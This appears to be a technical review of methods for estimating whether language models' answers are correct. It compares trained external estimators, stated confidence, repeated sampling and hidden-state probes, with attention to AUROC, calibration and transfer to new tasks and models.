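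These samples are small. The GPQA result depends on about 26 wrong answers and has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.12. On MMMU, the target models gave only eight wrong answers, and the margin is about ±0.19, so the result is compatible with chance.

Pinocchio's AUROC is 0.724 on the eight benchmarks where the target models were right at least 65% of the time, 0.909 on the five of medium difficulty, and 0.840 on the seven hardest. A customer-facing system usually answers most questions correctly, so 0.724 may be a better guide to Pinocchio's performance there than the pooled 0.863. Many of the easier benchmarks also involve images or specialist science, which could explain part of the lower score.

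Pinocchio's average of 0.726 among answers to the same question is unlikely to be due to chance. When Hayes and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the correctness labels within each question, the pooled AUROC never reached the actual 0.742. But the paper doesn't report how well stated confidence performs within a benchmark or within a question. Its AUROC could fall less than Pinocchio's in those comparisons, because stated confidence reflects benchmark difficulty less.

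### The weak judge

Hayes and colleagues also compared Pinocchio with an LLM judge. They asked GPT-5-mini for the probability that each answer was correct, without giving it a reference answer. The judge's AUROC was 0.532, barely above chance and lower than the 0.610 for the target models' own stated confidence.

This judge, GPT-5-mini, was at a disadvantage because it is one of the weaker target models. It also saw only the first 1,500 characters of each question and the first 800 of each response, so it may have missed some final answers. Pinocchio had the same limits, but it had trained on cropped responses. The judge's AUROC has an unusually narrow confidence interval, from 0.524 to 0.540, which suggests that the judge gave many answers the same score.

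In prompting tests by Xiao and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-32B read full responses, wrote out an analysis, and reached an AUROC of 0.833 on the easier questions of MMLU. A fair test on Pinocchio's benchmarks would use a judge at least as capable as the target model and give it the full response and room to reason. This would take far more compute per answer than Pinocchio does, but it would show what the training adds.

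Hayes and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options. On the same 1,718 text responses, Jev's AUROC was 0.666 and Pinocchio's was 0.868. The gap was 0.375 on LiveBench but 0.046 on GPQA, where Pinocchio was weak. Jev also gave different scores for identical requests, which changed its AUROC by roughly 0.02 between runs.

### Yes-or-no judgements on MMLU

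Xiao and colleagues compared their multi-target estimator with P(True), which a black-box user can't compute because it requires token probabilities. For the answers of Llama3-70B, the estimator did much better than the target model's own judgement:

| Source of the score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B's own P(True) | 79.8% | 0.584 | 0.200 |
| Multi-target estimator, 8 billion parameters | 82.2% | 0.849 | 0.025 |

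Accuracy is again the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong. For P(True), accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1. This happens when nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, because the probability for each misclassified answer then misses the true label by nearly 1. So Llama3-70B seems to have been almost certain of most of its judgments, including the wrong ones.

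The comparison used P(True) without recalibrating it, so the difference in calibration error overstates the estimator's advantage. The difference in AUROC doesn't have this problem. Even a question-only predictor built on Qwen2.5-72B reached an AUROC of 0.753 for Llama3-70B.

The paper gives more comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B, but most of them don't measure the target model's own confidence. The table lists AUROC for estimators trained and tested on the same benchmark, and for untrained alternatives:

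| Method | Model that gives the score | Llama: MMLU | Llama: TriviaQA | Gemma: MMLU | Gemma: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probably Qwen3-8B | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.707 | 0.687 |
| Stated percentage | Probably Qwen3-8B | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.738 | 0.687 |
| Stated percentage | Qwen3-32B | 0.833 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.747 |
| Single-target estimator | Trained Qwen3-8B | 0.857 | 0.895 | 0.811 | 0.843 |
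| Multi-target estimator | Trained Qwen3-8B | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.865 | 0.881 |

The paper doesn't name the model behind the first two rows. One appendix describes the P(True) figure for Llama-3.1-8B as that model's own. But in another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.717 on its own answers, while untrained Qwen3-8B had 0.819 on them, much closer to the 0.807 in the table. The discussion of stated percentages also refers to Qwen3-8B. If the first two rows do come from Qwen3-8B, they show what fine-tuning adds to that model rather than how the estimator compares with the target model.

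The untrained methods had calibration errors of 0.136 to 0.219 across the two benchmarks, compared with 0.023 to 0.029 for the multi-target estimator. The researchers again recalibrated only the estimator. P(True) classified 78.9% of Gemma3-27B's MMLU answers correctly, and the multi-target estimator classified 83.6% correctly. Calling every answer correct would have been right 78.8% of the time.

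Results for three smaller models allow a more direct comparison with the target model's own P(True), apparently also on MMLU:

| Target model | AUROC: own P(True) | AUROC: multi-target estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.695 | 0.878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.717 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.794 | 0.867 |

Another table in the paper gives lower values for the first two models' own P(True), 0.565 and 0.668, and the paper does not explain the difference. The estimator scores higher with either set of values, but its lead varies by target model. The lead is smallest for Qwen3-32B, which was absent from the estimator's training, and second smallest for Qwen3-8B.

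These comparisons use one benchmark at a time, so the estimator can't gain by learning that one benchmark is harder than another. The estimator still has a large advantage in ranking, which makes these comparisons stronger evidence than Pinocchio's pooled result. Their main limitation is that the target models are older and smaller than the ones people now use through commercial APIs.

### Repeated sampling and token probabilities

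Hayes and colleagues first tested repeated sampling with a substitute model, drawing five answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to estimate the reliability of other models' answers. The AUROC was about 0.47, but this is little evidence of how well sampling the target models themselves would work.

They then did so with three target models. For each of 700 difficult text questions, they drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and they ran similar tests on two larger models:

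| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-4.1-30B | Devstral-2-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Best similarity measure from Lin and colleagues | 0.553 | 0.534 | 0.520 |
| SPUQ, which also varies the prompt | 0.482 | 0.588 | 0.553 |
| LofreeCP, a conformal method without token scores | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.497 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

Drawing more answers didn't help. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.476 with 10 answers, 0.486 with 20 and 0.477 with 40. The researchers suggest two causes. The software that groups answers by meaning handles long solutions poorly because it was trained on short sentence pairs. The target model may also follow the same wrong line of reasoning every time, which better grouping could not fix.

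Semantic entropy did better on questions with short answers, scoring 0.740 on TriviaQA, 0.679 on BoolQ and 0.629 on NaturalQA with the same target model and software. The paper doesn't give Pinocchio's scores on these benchmarks. In the separate tests by Xiao and colleagues, a trained estimator scored 0.905 on TriviaQA for the same target model. Their questions and grading may have differed, so this score is only roughly comparable with semantic entropy's 0.740.

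The pooled results on the difficult questions exaggerate Pinocchio's lead. They combine 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks, on which Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 2% to 53%. A lookup table that scored each question by Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on its benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. The table's figure is slightly too high because it uses the test results, and Pinocchio had no record of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. But Pinocchio had learned from other models which benchmarks are hard, while a sampling method scores each question separately.

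The results for each benchmark give a better picture:

| Benchmark | Correct answers out of 100 | AUROC: best sampling method | AUROC: Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 53 | 0.682 | 0.951 |
| ChemBench | 43 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| GPQA | 29 | 0.556 | 0.598 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.630 | 0.869 |
| OmniMath | 6 | 0.876 | 0.783 |
| BBEH | 3 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| SimpleQA | 2 | 0.827 | 0.791 |

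Pinocchio averages 0.745 over the seven benchmarks, and LofreeCP, the sampling method with the highest average, gets 0.632. This gap of 0.113 is smaller than the 0.237 gap in the pooled test. Most of Pinocchio's lead comes from LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam. On ChemBench and GPQA, no method is much better than chance. The last three rows each depend on six or fewer correct answers, which is too few to show which method is better.

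Token probabilities also failed on the difficult questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of a response's tokens had an AUROC of 0.413, so wrong answers tended to contain more probable tokens than right ones. Summing the log-probabilities gave 0.521. These results are also pooled across benchmarks, and a benchmark with one-word answers produces very different token scores from one with long solutions. The same table lists 0.610 for stated confidence, exactly the main comparison's figure for other target models, so it may not be a separate measurement.

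### Borrowing another model's confidence

Before researchers trained estimators on several models' answers, some used an outside model without training it for this task. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) took answers from GPT-4, which gave no token probabilities at the time, and confidence scores from Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 answered each question itself, and the probability of its own chosen option was used as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. Llama 2 never saw GPT-4's answer, so this method works like a question-only predictor.

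"Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show" compares GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's confidence in GPT-4's answers on 12 multiple-choice datasets. Its main measure is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the accuracy on the most confident share of answers, averaged over all possible shares. Random scores give GPT-4's overall accuracy, 73.5%. GPT-4's stated confidence gives 80.5%, and Llama 2's confidence gives 82.1%.

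AUROC shows how small this improvement was for the strongest model:

| Target model | Stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Borrowing worked because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between GPT-4's and Llama 2's correctness on each question was 0.39. For the smaller Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, it was 0.19.

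For GPT-4, combining its stated confidence with Llama 2's confidence score worked better than using either alone. GPT-4 gave only eight different confidence values across all the datasets, and half of its answers had a confidence of 0.9. Shrivastava and colleagues found that giving Llama 2's score a weight of just 0.1% raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.646 to 0.692. A weight this small mainly breaks ties and leaves GPT-4's own ranking almost unchanged. AUROC rose to 0.741 when they replaced GPT-4's single stated confidence with a score based on several sampled ones and mixed in Llama 2's confidence.

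A developer can try the same combination with a trained estimator by fitting a logistic regression on its score and the target model's stated confidence. If the combination ranks new answers better than the estimator alone, the extra request to the target model provides information the estimator missed.

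## Whether a model knows more about its own answers than an outsider can learn

A trained estimator ranks answers better than the target model's stated confidence does, but the target model may hold better information than it states. Suppose a model gives birth years for 100 obscure mathematicians. It recalls 50 of them, with 90% accuracy, and guesses the other 50, with 10% accuracy. The recalled and guessed answers look alike, so an estimator that doesn't know the dates has to give every answer a probability of 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.25 and its AUROC is 0.5. If the model's hidden states differ between recall and guessing, a classifier that reads them can give recalled answers a probability of 0.9 and guesses 0.1, for a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.90.

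Researchers call this privileged knowledge: information inside a model that an outside observer can't recover. Where it exists, it puts a ceiling on estimators that read only text. Take two calibrated predictors, one with the text alone and one with the text and the hidden states. The gap between their Brier scores is

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{text}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{text+states}} = \text{average of } (p_{\text{text+states}} - p_{\text{text}})^2$$

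In the example, the two probabilities always differ by 0.4, and 0.4² is the 0.16 difference between the scores.

How accurate an outside estimator can be depends on what it knows. The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct, so an estimator that knew the birth years, or could look them up, would gain nothing from the hidden states. A fair test therefore compares an insider and an outsider with the same training labels and similar general knowledge.

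A model's hidden states, which a black-box user can't read, could contain privileged knowledge about its answers that doesn't appear in its replies.

### An early challenge to self-knowledge

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea, which they attribute to Kadavath and colleagues, that language models are best at evaluating their own output. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded examples from 16 benchmarks, using the same "i" and "ii" replies that Pinocchio now uses. Capable models readily learned to estimate whether other models' answers were correct without any knowledge of those models' internals, an ability that external estimators rely on. The finding left open whether a model can still judge its own answers better than an outsider can.

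### Two models predict each other's correctness

Xiao and colleagues compared insiders and outsiders directly. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, with and without the target model's response. The two models have the same number of layers and equally large hidden states, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. Accuracy is the predictor's:

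| Target model | Predictor | Accuracy: answer hidden | AUROC: answer hidden | Accuracy: answer shown | AUROC: answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the predictors saw the answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. Self-prediction may also be at a disadvantage here because a model that made a mistake when writing an answer may repeat it when checking that answer.

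When the answer is hidden, both models have to predict correctness from the question alone, so neither can spot a wrong answer by comparing it with the right one. The two predictors still aren't exactly equal, because a model that can solve a question may also be better at judging how hard it is.

Accuracy is not very informative when the answer is hidden, because calling every answer correct would be right about 78.3% of the time for Llama and 83.5% for Qwen, slightly better than any of the four predictors. AUROC is more informative. The two models have about the same AUROC when predicting whether Llama's answers are correct, but Qwen's is 0.031 higher than Llama's when predicting Qwen's answers.

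That difference could come from self-knowledge or from Qwen being the better predictor in general. Averaging the insider's lead over both target models separates the two, because a general advantage for Qwen adds to the lead on one target and subtracts the same amount on the other. The same calculation works for the smaller pairs that Xiao and colleagues tested:

| Pair of models | Insider's average AUROC lead: answer hidden | Answer shown |
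|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | +0.013 | −0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | +0.009 | −0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | +0.005 | Not reported |

When the answer is hidden, the model that produced it predicts its correctness slightly better than the outside model does in all three pairs, but results for the same model can vary by a similar amount between training runs. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.719 at predicting its own correctness in one comparison and 0.730 in another.

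Fine-tuning might overwrite a model's knowledge of itself, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models that had not been fine-tuned judge their own and one another's answers. The models averaged an AUROC of 0.685 on their own answers and 0.694 on the others'. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers.

This kind of training revealed no clear sign of privileged knowledge on MMLU, but the crossed design can't rule it out. When the answer is withheld, the predictor sees only the question, so it has no access to signals that arise while the target model writes its response. When the answer is shown, the predictor reads the finished text instead of using the hidden states that produced it.

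### How agreement between models hides private knowledge

An outsider can also match an insider because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma's hidden states showed perfectly whether Gemma would answer a factual question correctly, but contained nothing specific to Llama. A classifier reading Gemma's states could still predict Llama's correctness with about 80% accuracy. A classifier reading Llama's own states might score the same if they contained a real but weaker signal.

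To separate these cases, Ashuach and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a target model's correctness from hidden states at the last token of the question. The states came either from the target model or from another model given the same question. The main targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained the classifiers on all kinds of questions, then also tested them on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The imaginary classifier that reads Gemma's success would be wrong on every question in this disagreement subset.

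The table shows the AUROC from the target's own states minus the AUROC from the best outside language model, averaged over layers. It covers the three factual datasets and includes a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both a target and an outside predictor:

| Target model | Mintaka: all | Mintaka: disagreement | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: disagreement | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
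| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

When all questions are included, only Gemma's own states have a statistically significant advantage. In the main comparison, Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so its advantage may reflect better representations of the questions rather than self-knowledge. On the disagreement subsets, the target's own states have a significant advantage for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. Before the researchers added Qwen3-32B, all nine factual comparisons were significant.

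This advantage did not appear in mathematics. On the disagreement subsets of MATH, the target's own states did worse than the best outside states for all four models, by 0.004 to 0.011. On the full GSM1K test, a set of grade-school problems, outside states did better by 0.011 to 0.025. GSM1K's disagreement subsets contain only 142 to 216 questions for each pair of the main models, so results on them are imprecise.

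Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect, while factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the insider's advantage is near zero in the early layers, appears about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grows with depth, whereas on MATH it fluctuates around zero throughout.

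### How large the private signal is

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning 5% of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. That is about 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The published percentages imply that the insider's AUROC on the factual disagreement subsets was only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the three main models, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the subset range to about 0.53 to 0.59. The private signal is therefore weak, at least as measured by these classifiers.

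A stronger method might find more. Small neural networks gave the same pattern as logistic regression, but both leave the language model's hidden states unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues found that a classifier on fixed hidden states did not give good results on open-ended MMLU questions, and that fine-tuning the underlying model worked better.

The disagreement test may also exaggerate the insider's advantage. On every question in the subset, the outside model's success is the opposite of the target's, so any information its states carry about its own success is misleading. Part of the gap could come from this misleading signal instead of useful information in the target's states. Ashuach and colleagues reject the explanation that these questions are harder for every classifier, because performance drops much more for the outside classifiers than for the insiders. But the misleading signal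 would also produce a larger drop for the outside classifiers.

A cleaner test would be to train one classifier on the outside model's states and another on both models' states, then compare the two classifiers on all questions. If adding the target model's states improves the predictions, those states contain information that the outside model's states lack.

None of these classifiers reads the answer. An external estimator that reads it can recognise a false date or a faulty step, which may make up for some of the private information it lacks. The gaps in the table therefore don't measure how accurate estimators such as Pinocchio could become.

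### Predicting behaviour is a different task

Models may have more privileged knowledge of how they make decisions than of whether those decisions are right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the benefit of an explanation is

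$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

This is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes. To test for privileged knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same original answer:

| Model family | Benefit: own explanation | Benefit: another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
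|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation helped more than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero. Some models might have used their private reasoning text to write their explanations, but the advantage also appeared for the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text.

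The effect is small. Other models' explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit. If the predictions are 75% accurate without an explanation, the largest difference in the table is about one extra correct prediction in 100.

Predicting a model's answer is also different from predicting whether that answer is right. A model that diagnoses heart disease in every patient is perfectly predictable and often wrong. Its explanation could describe this rule exactly without containing any information about which patients are healthy. An external estimator already has the model's answer, so better predictions of the model's behaviour don't necessarily help it. The experiment is relevant to black-box users because some private information reached the text of the explanations.

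### Reading hidden states compared with asking

Asking a model for its confidence often fails to bring out information that its internals contain. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, compared the two approaches on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. One set of classifiers read the hidden state behind the first token of the answer. Another used the logit lens, a technique that converts the hidden states at each layer into probabilities for the next token. The averages over the six models are:

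| Source of the score | AUROC: TriviaQA | AUROC: MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence before the answer | 0.624 | 0.517 |
| Asking for confidence after the answer | 0.641 | 0.567 |
| Classifier on hidden states, best layer | 0.675 | 0.700 |
| Classifier on logit-lens measurements | 0.810 | 0.805 |

The gap between asking a model about its answers and examining its internal states varies widely. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B scored 0.512 when asked and 0.847 with the logit lens. For Llama 3 8B, asking worked almost as well as the logit lens, with scores of 0.783 and 0.790.

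This comparison doesn't isolate privileged knowledge. The classifiers learned from about 5,200 graded TriviaQA answers or 14,000 MMLU answers, while the models received no such training before stating their confidence. An outside estimator could learn some of the same information from those labels, such as which questions are hard. Liu and colleagues didn't include an outside estimator, so their results show a weakness of asking models for their confidence but don't establish a limit on what can be learned from text.

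For a developer with only black-box access, the crossed experiment removes one reason to build the estimator on a model related to the target, since the estimator's knowledge of the subject matters more than that relationship. If *Masked by Consensus* is right about factual recall, the estimator is most likely to miss private information when it doesn't know the fact in question. A larger estimator or a search tool could supply some of the missing knowledge without access to the target. For mathematical questions, there is no evidence so far that the target's hidden states would provide anything an outside model can't learn.

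A developer who runs the target model can train the same estimator with and without the model's hidden states and check whether they improve its ranking of new answers. An API customer can run the same test with the model's explanations instead of its hidden states. Results for factual recall and reasoning should be reported separately, because an average could hide an advantage that exists only for facts.

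## Using an estimator on new tasks and new target models

Developers often replace target models, and users ask questions that no benchmark covers. An estimator is more useful if it still works after such changes, because collecting thousands of new labels takes about as much work as starting again. A new task or target model can damage an estimator's ranking, its calibration or both. Calibration is easier to repair, since about a hundred graded answers can be enough, while restoring the ranking usually takes more training.

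### From one benchmark to another

Xiao and colleagues trained their multi-target estimator on answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions and tested it on answers to TriviaQA's open ones. The results appear to cover a single target model, Llama-3.1-8B, because they match that model's figures elsewhere in the paper:

| Method | Training questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | None | 0.839 | 0.155 |
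| Single-target estimator | TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Multi-target estimator | MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Multi-target estimator, recalibrated | MMLU | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Multi-target estimator | TriviaQA | 0.905 | 0.029 |

The multi-target estimator trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as the single-target estimator trained on TriviaQA. These estimators differ in both their training questions and their number of target models. When both estimators were multi-target, training on MMLU instead of TriviaQA lowered AUROC by only 0.009.

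Calibration worsened much more. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA set, or roughly 700 answers, removed most of the calibration error. It also raised the share of answers the estimator classified correctly from 82.8% to 84.4%, because some scores moved across the 0.5 cut-off.

This transfer is fairly easy because both benchmarks mainly test knowledge, and the estimator had already trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MMLU. The estimator did work despite a change in response format and length, which averaged 70 tokens on TriviaQA and 198 on MMLU.

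Xiao and colleagues also trained one estimator on both benchmarks, and it ranked answers slightly better on each than an estimator trained on that benchmark alone. For Gemma3-27B, AUROC rose from 0.865 to 0.871 on MMLU and from 0.881 to 0.892 on TriviaQA. Calibration didn't always improve, and for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, calibration error rose from 0.029 to 0.046. The experiment doesn't show how well the combined estimator would do on a third task.

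### Leaving out five benchmarks at a time

Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on more varied tasks. They divided their 20 benchmarks into four groups of five and trained four estimators, leaving out a different group each time. AUROC averaged 0.877 on the benchmarks used in training and 0.875 on those left out, which suggests that Pinocchio performs almost as well on new benchmarks.

However, each of these figures pools answers from several benchmarks, so it also rewards an estimator for recognising the hard ones. The third column below estimates how much this could contribute, using the AUROC of a lookup table of benchmark accuracies from Pinocchio's main test. The last column averages the AUROC within each benchmark in that test, where the estimator had trained on all 20:

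| Benchmarks left out | AUROC, left out | AUROC, lookup table | AUROC within a benchmark, not left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, HallusionBench, MathVerse, MM-Vet, VizWiz | 0.866 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, MMMU, MMStar, OmniMath, SimpleQA | 0.885 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| BBEH, CharXiv, MathVision, MathVista, RealWorldQA | 0.876 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| ARC-AGI, ChemBench, Humanity's Last Exam with images, LiveBench, PRBench | 0.872 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

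The second group has the highest AUROC when left out, even though Pinocchio ranks answers within that group's benchmarks less well than within any other group's. The second group's benchmarks differ most in difficulty, with accuracies from 17% to 88%, so recognising the hard benchmarks raises AUROC more there.

Pinocchio had no accuracy figures for the excluded benchmarks, so it must have estimated their difficulty from the text and images. This is useful if a product receives both easy and hard requests. A developer whose questions are all of one kind needs the AUROC within each excluded benchmark, but the published results include only the pooled AUROC.

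The benchmark's name may have helped too, since Hayes and colleagues don't say whether they left it in the prompt for the excluded benchmarks. A name absent from the estimator's training could still help, because the underlying language model's pre-training data may have included text about Humanity's Last Exam.

The training set also included benchmarks similar to the excluded ones. When the researchers left out the text version of Humanity's Last Exam, they kept the version with images. No excluded group contained more than two of the four mathematics benchmarks, so at least two always remained in the training set.

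Pooling has a similar effect in other work on detecting false answers. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on features from nearly 30 queries per question and reported an AUROC of 0.812 on a mixture of seven question sets. When they trained and tested a classifier on each set separately, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Smaller training sets may explain part of that drop, but the share of false answers also varied across the sets, from 27% to 85%. Based on the paper's counts, a classifier that used only each set's share of false answers would have an AUROC of about 0.78 on the mixture.

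### More distant tasks

In a harder test, Hayes and colleagues left whole groups of subject areas out of training, so fewer related benchmarks remained. They report that Pinocchio ranked answers worse here than on unfamiliar target models, though they give no AUROC. Its calibration error was 0.271. The small loss in the five-benchmark test therefore seems to depend on having similar tasks in training.

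Pinocchio was also tested on predicting whether generated images accurately showed what their prompts described, using 3,750 images from five generators. It had been trained on text and image questions but not on this task, and it reached an AUROC of 0.736. After training on graded images from four of the generators, it averaged 0.953 on the fifth.

Pinocchio's AUROC for predicting whether a single step of a written solution was correct was 0.53, close to chance, so it can't be used to locate the mistake in a response, even if it predicts well whether whole responses are correct. All of its training data is in English, and the paper reports no test in another language.

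### Detectors that read hidden states

Detectors that read the target model's hidden states have transferred much less well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested several on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that people had checked for claims the source material doesn't support. The responses answer questions, summarise articles or turn structured data into text.

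The three tasks differ in difficulty. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text responses contained an unsupported claim, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A classifier whose only input was whether a response came from the data-to-text task had an AUROC of 0.712 on the combined set. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares how much a response draws on the source with how much it draws on the model's memory, scored 0.732. On the individual tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.395 to 0.636.

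The researchers then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, whose questions refer to a given passage:

| Detector | AUROC: RAGTruth | AUROC: SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network on hidden states | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

All four detectors fell to near chance. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned features of particular tasks or datasets. As evidence, they showed that a logistic regression on Llama 2's hidden states could identify the data-to-text task perfectly.

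These results can't establish whether text transfers better than hidden states, because the estimators were also trained and tested differently. The detectors learned from one dataset with three tasks, while Pinocchio still trained on 15 benchmarks after each exclusion. The detectors also relied on a small classifier or a few tuned settings, whereas a text-based estimator starts from a language model that can already answer many of the questions. The SQuAD test covers a single dataset, so the detectors couldn't gain from differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

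The TriviaQA result is the better comparison because it also uses one training benchmark and one test benchmark. In that test, the text-based estimator kept its full ranking ability. A researcher could find out whether the estimator's input or its size explains the difference by training a language model on the text and a classifier on the hidden states, using the same graded answers, and testing both on the same new benchmark.

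### Target models absent from training

Xiao and colleagues tested their multi-target estimator on MMLU answers from two models whose answers it had never seen:

| Method | AUROC: Phi-3-mini | AUROC: Qwen3-32B | ECE: Phi-3-mini | ECE: Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's own P(True) | 0.643 | 0.861 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| Single-target estimator, trained on this target | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
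| Multi-target estimator, not trained on this target | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.017 | 0.029 |

For Phi-3-mini, an estimator trained on labels from eight other models did better than one trained on Phi-3-mini's own labels. For Qwen3-32B, the two estimators ranked answers equally well. The gain over the target's own P(True) was large for Phi-3-mini but only 0.016 for Qwen3-32B, so an external estimator adds little when a model can already judge its own answers well. But a black-box user couldn't obtain that P(True).

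The calibration error stayed low for both models without recalibration. The test questions were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the training questions. The estimator had also trained on models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a range that includes both new models, and several of the training models were related to Qwen3-32B.

Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on 13 unfamiliar models from eight organisations:

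| Target model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.863 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 |
| Devstral-2-24B | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.825 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.802 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.793 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 |

Pinocchio averages 0.814 on the new models, compared with 0.862 on the models whose answers it trained on. The five commercial models average 0.818 and the eight open ones 0.812, so neither group alone accounts for the drop. Training on models from the same family did not guarantee good results. Pinocchio trained on two Claude models but did worst on Claude Opus 4.6, and it did best on a Gemini model despite having trained on no Gemini models.

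GPT-6 Astra is the strictest case because OpenAI released it after Pinocchio's training and the test used held-out questions. The test included 380 answers. If half of them were right, the margin of error on 0.804 is about ±0.045, so the loss could be anywhere from small to fairly large.

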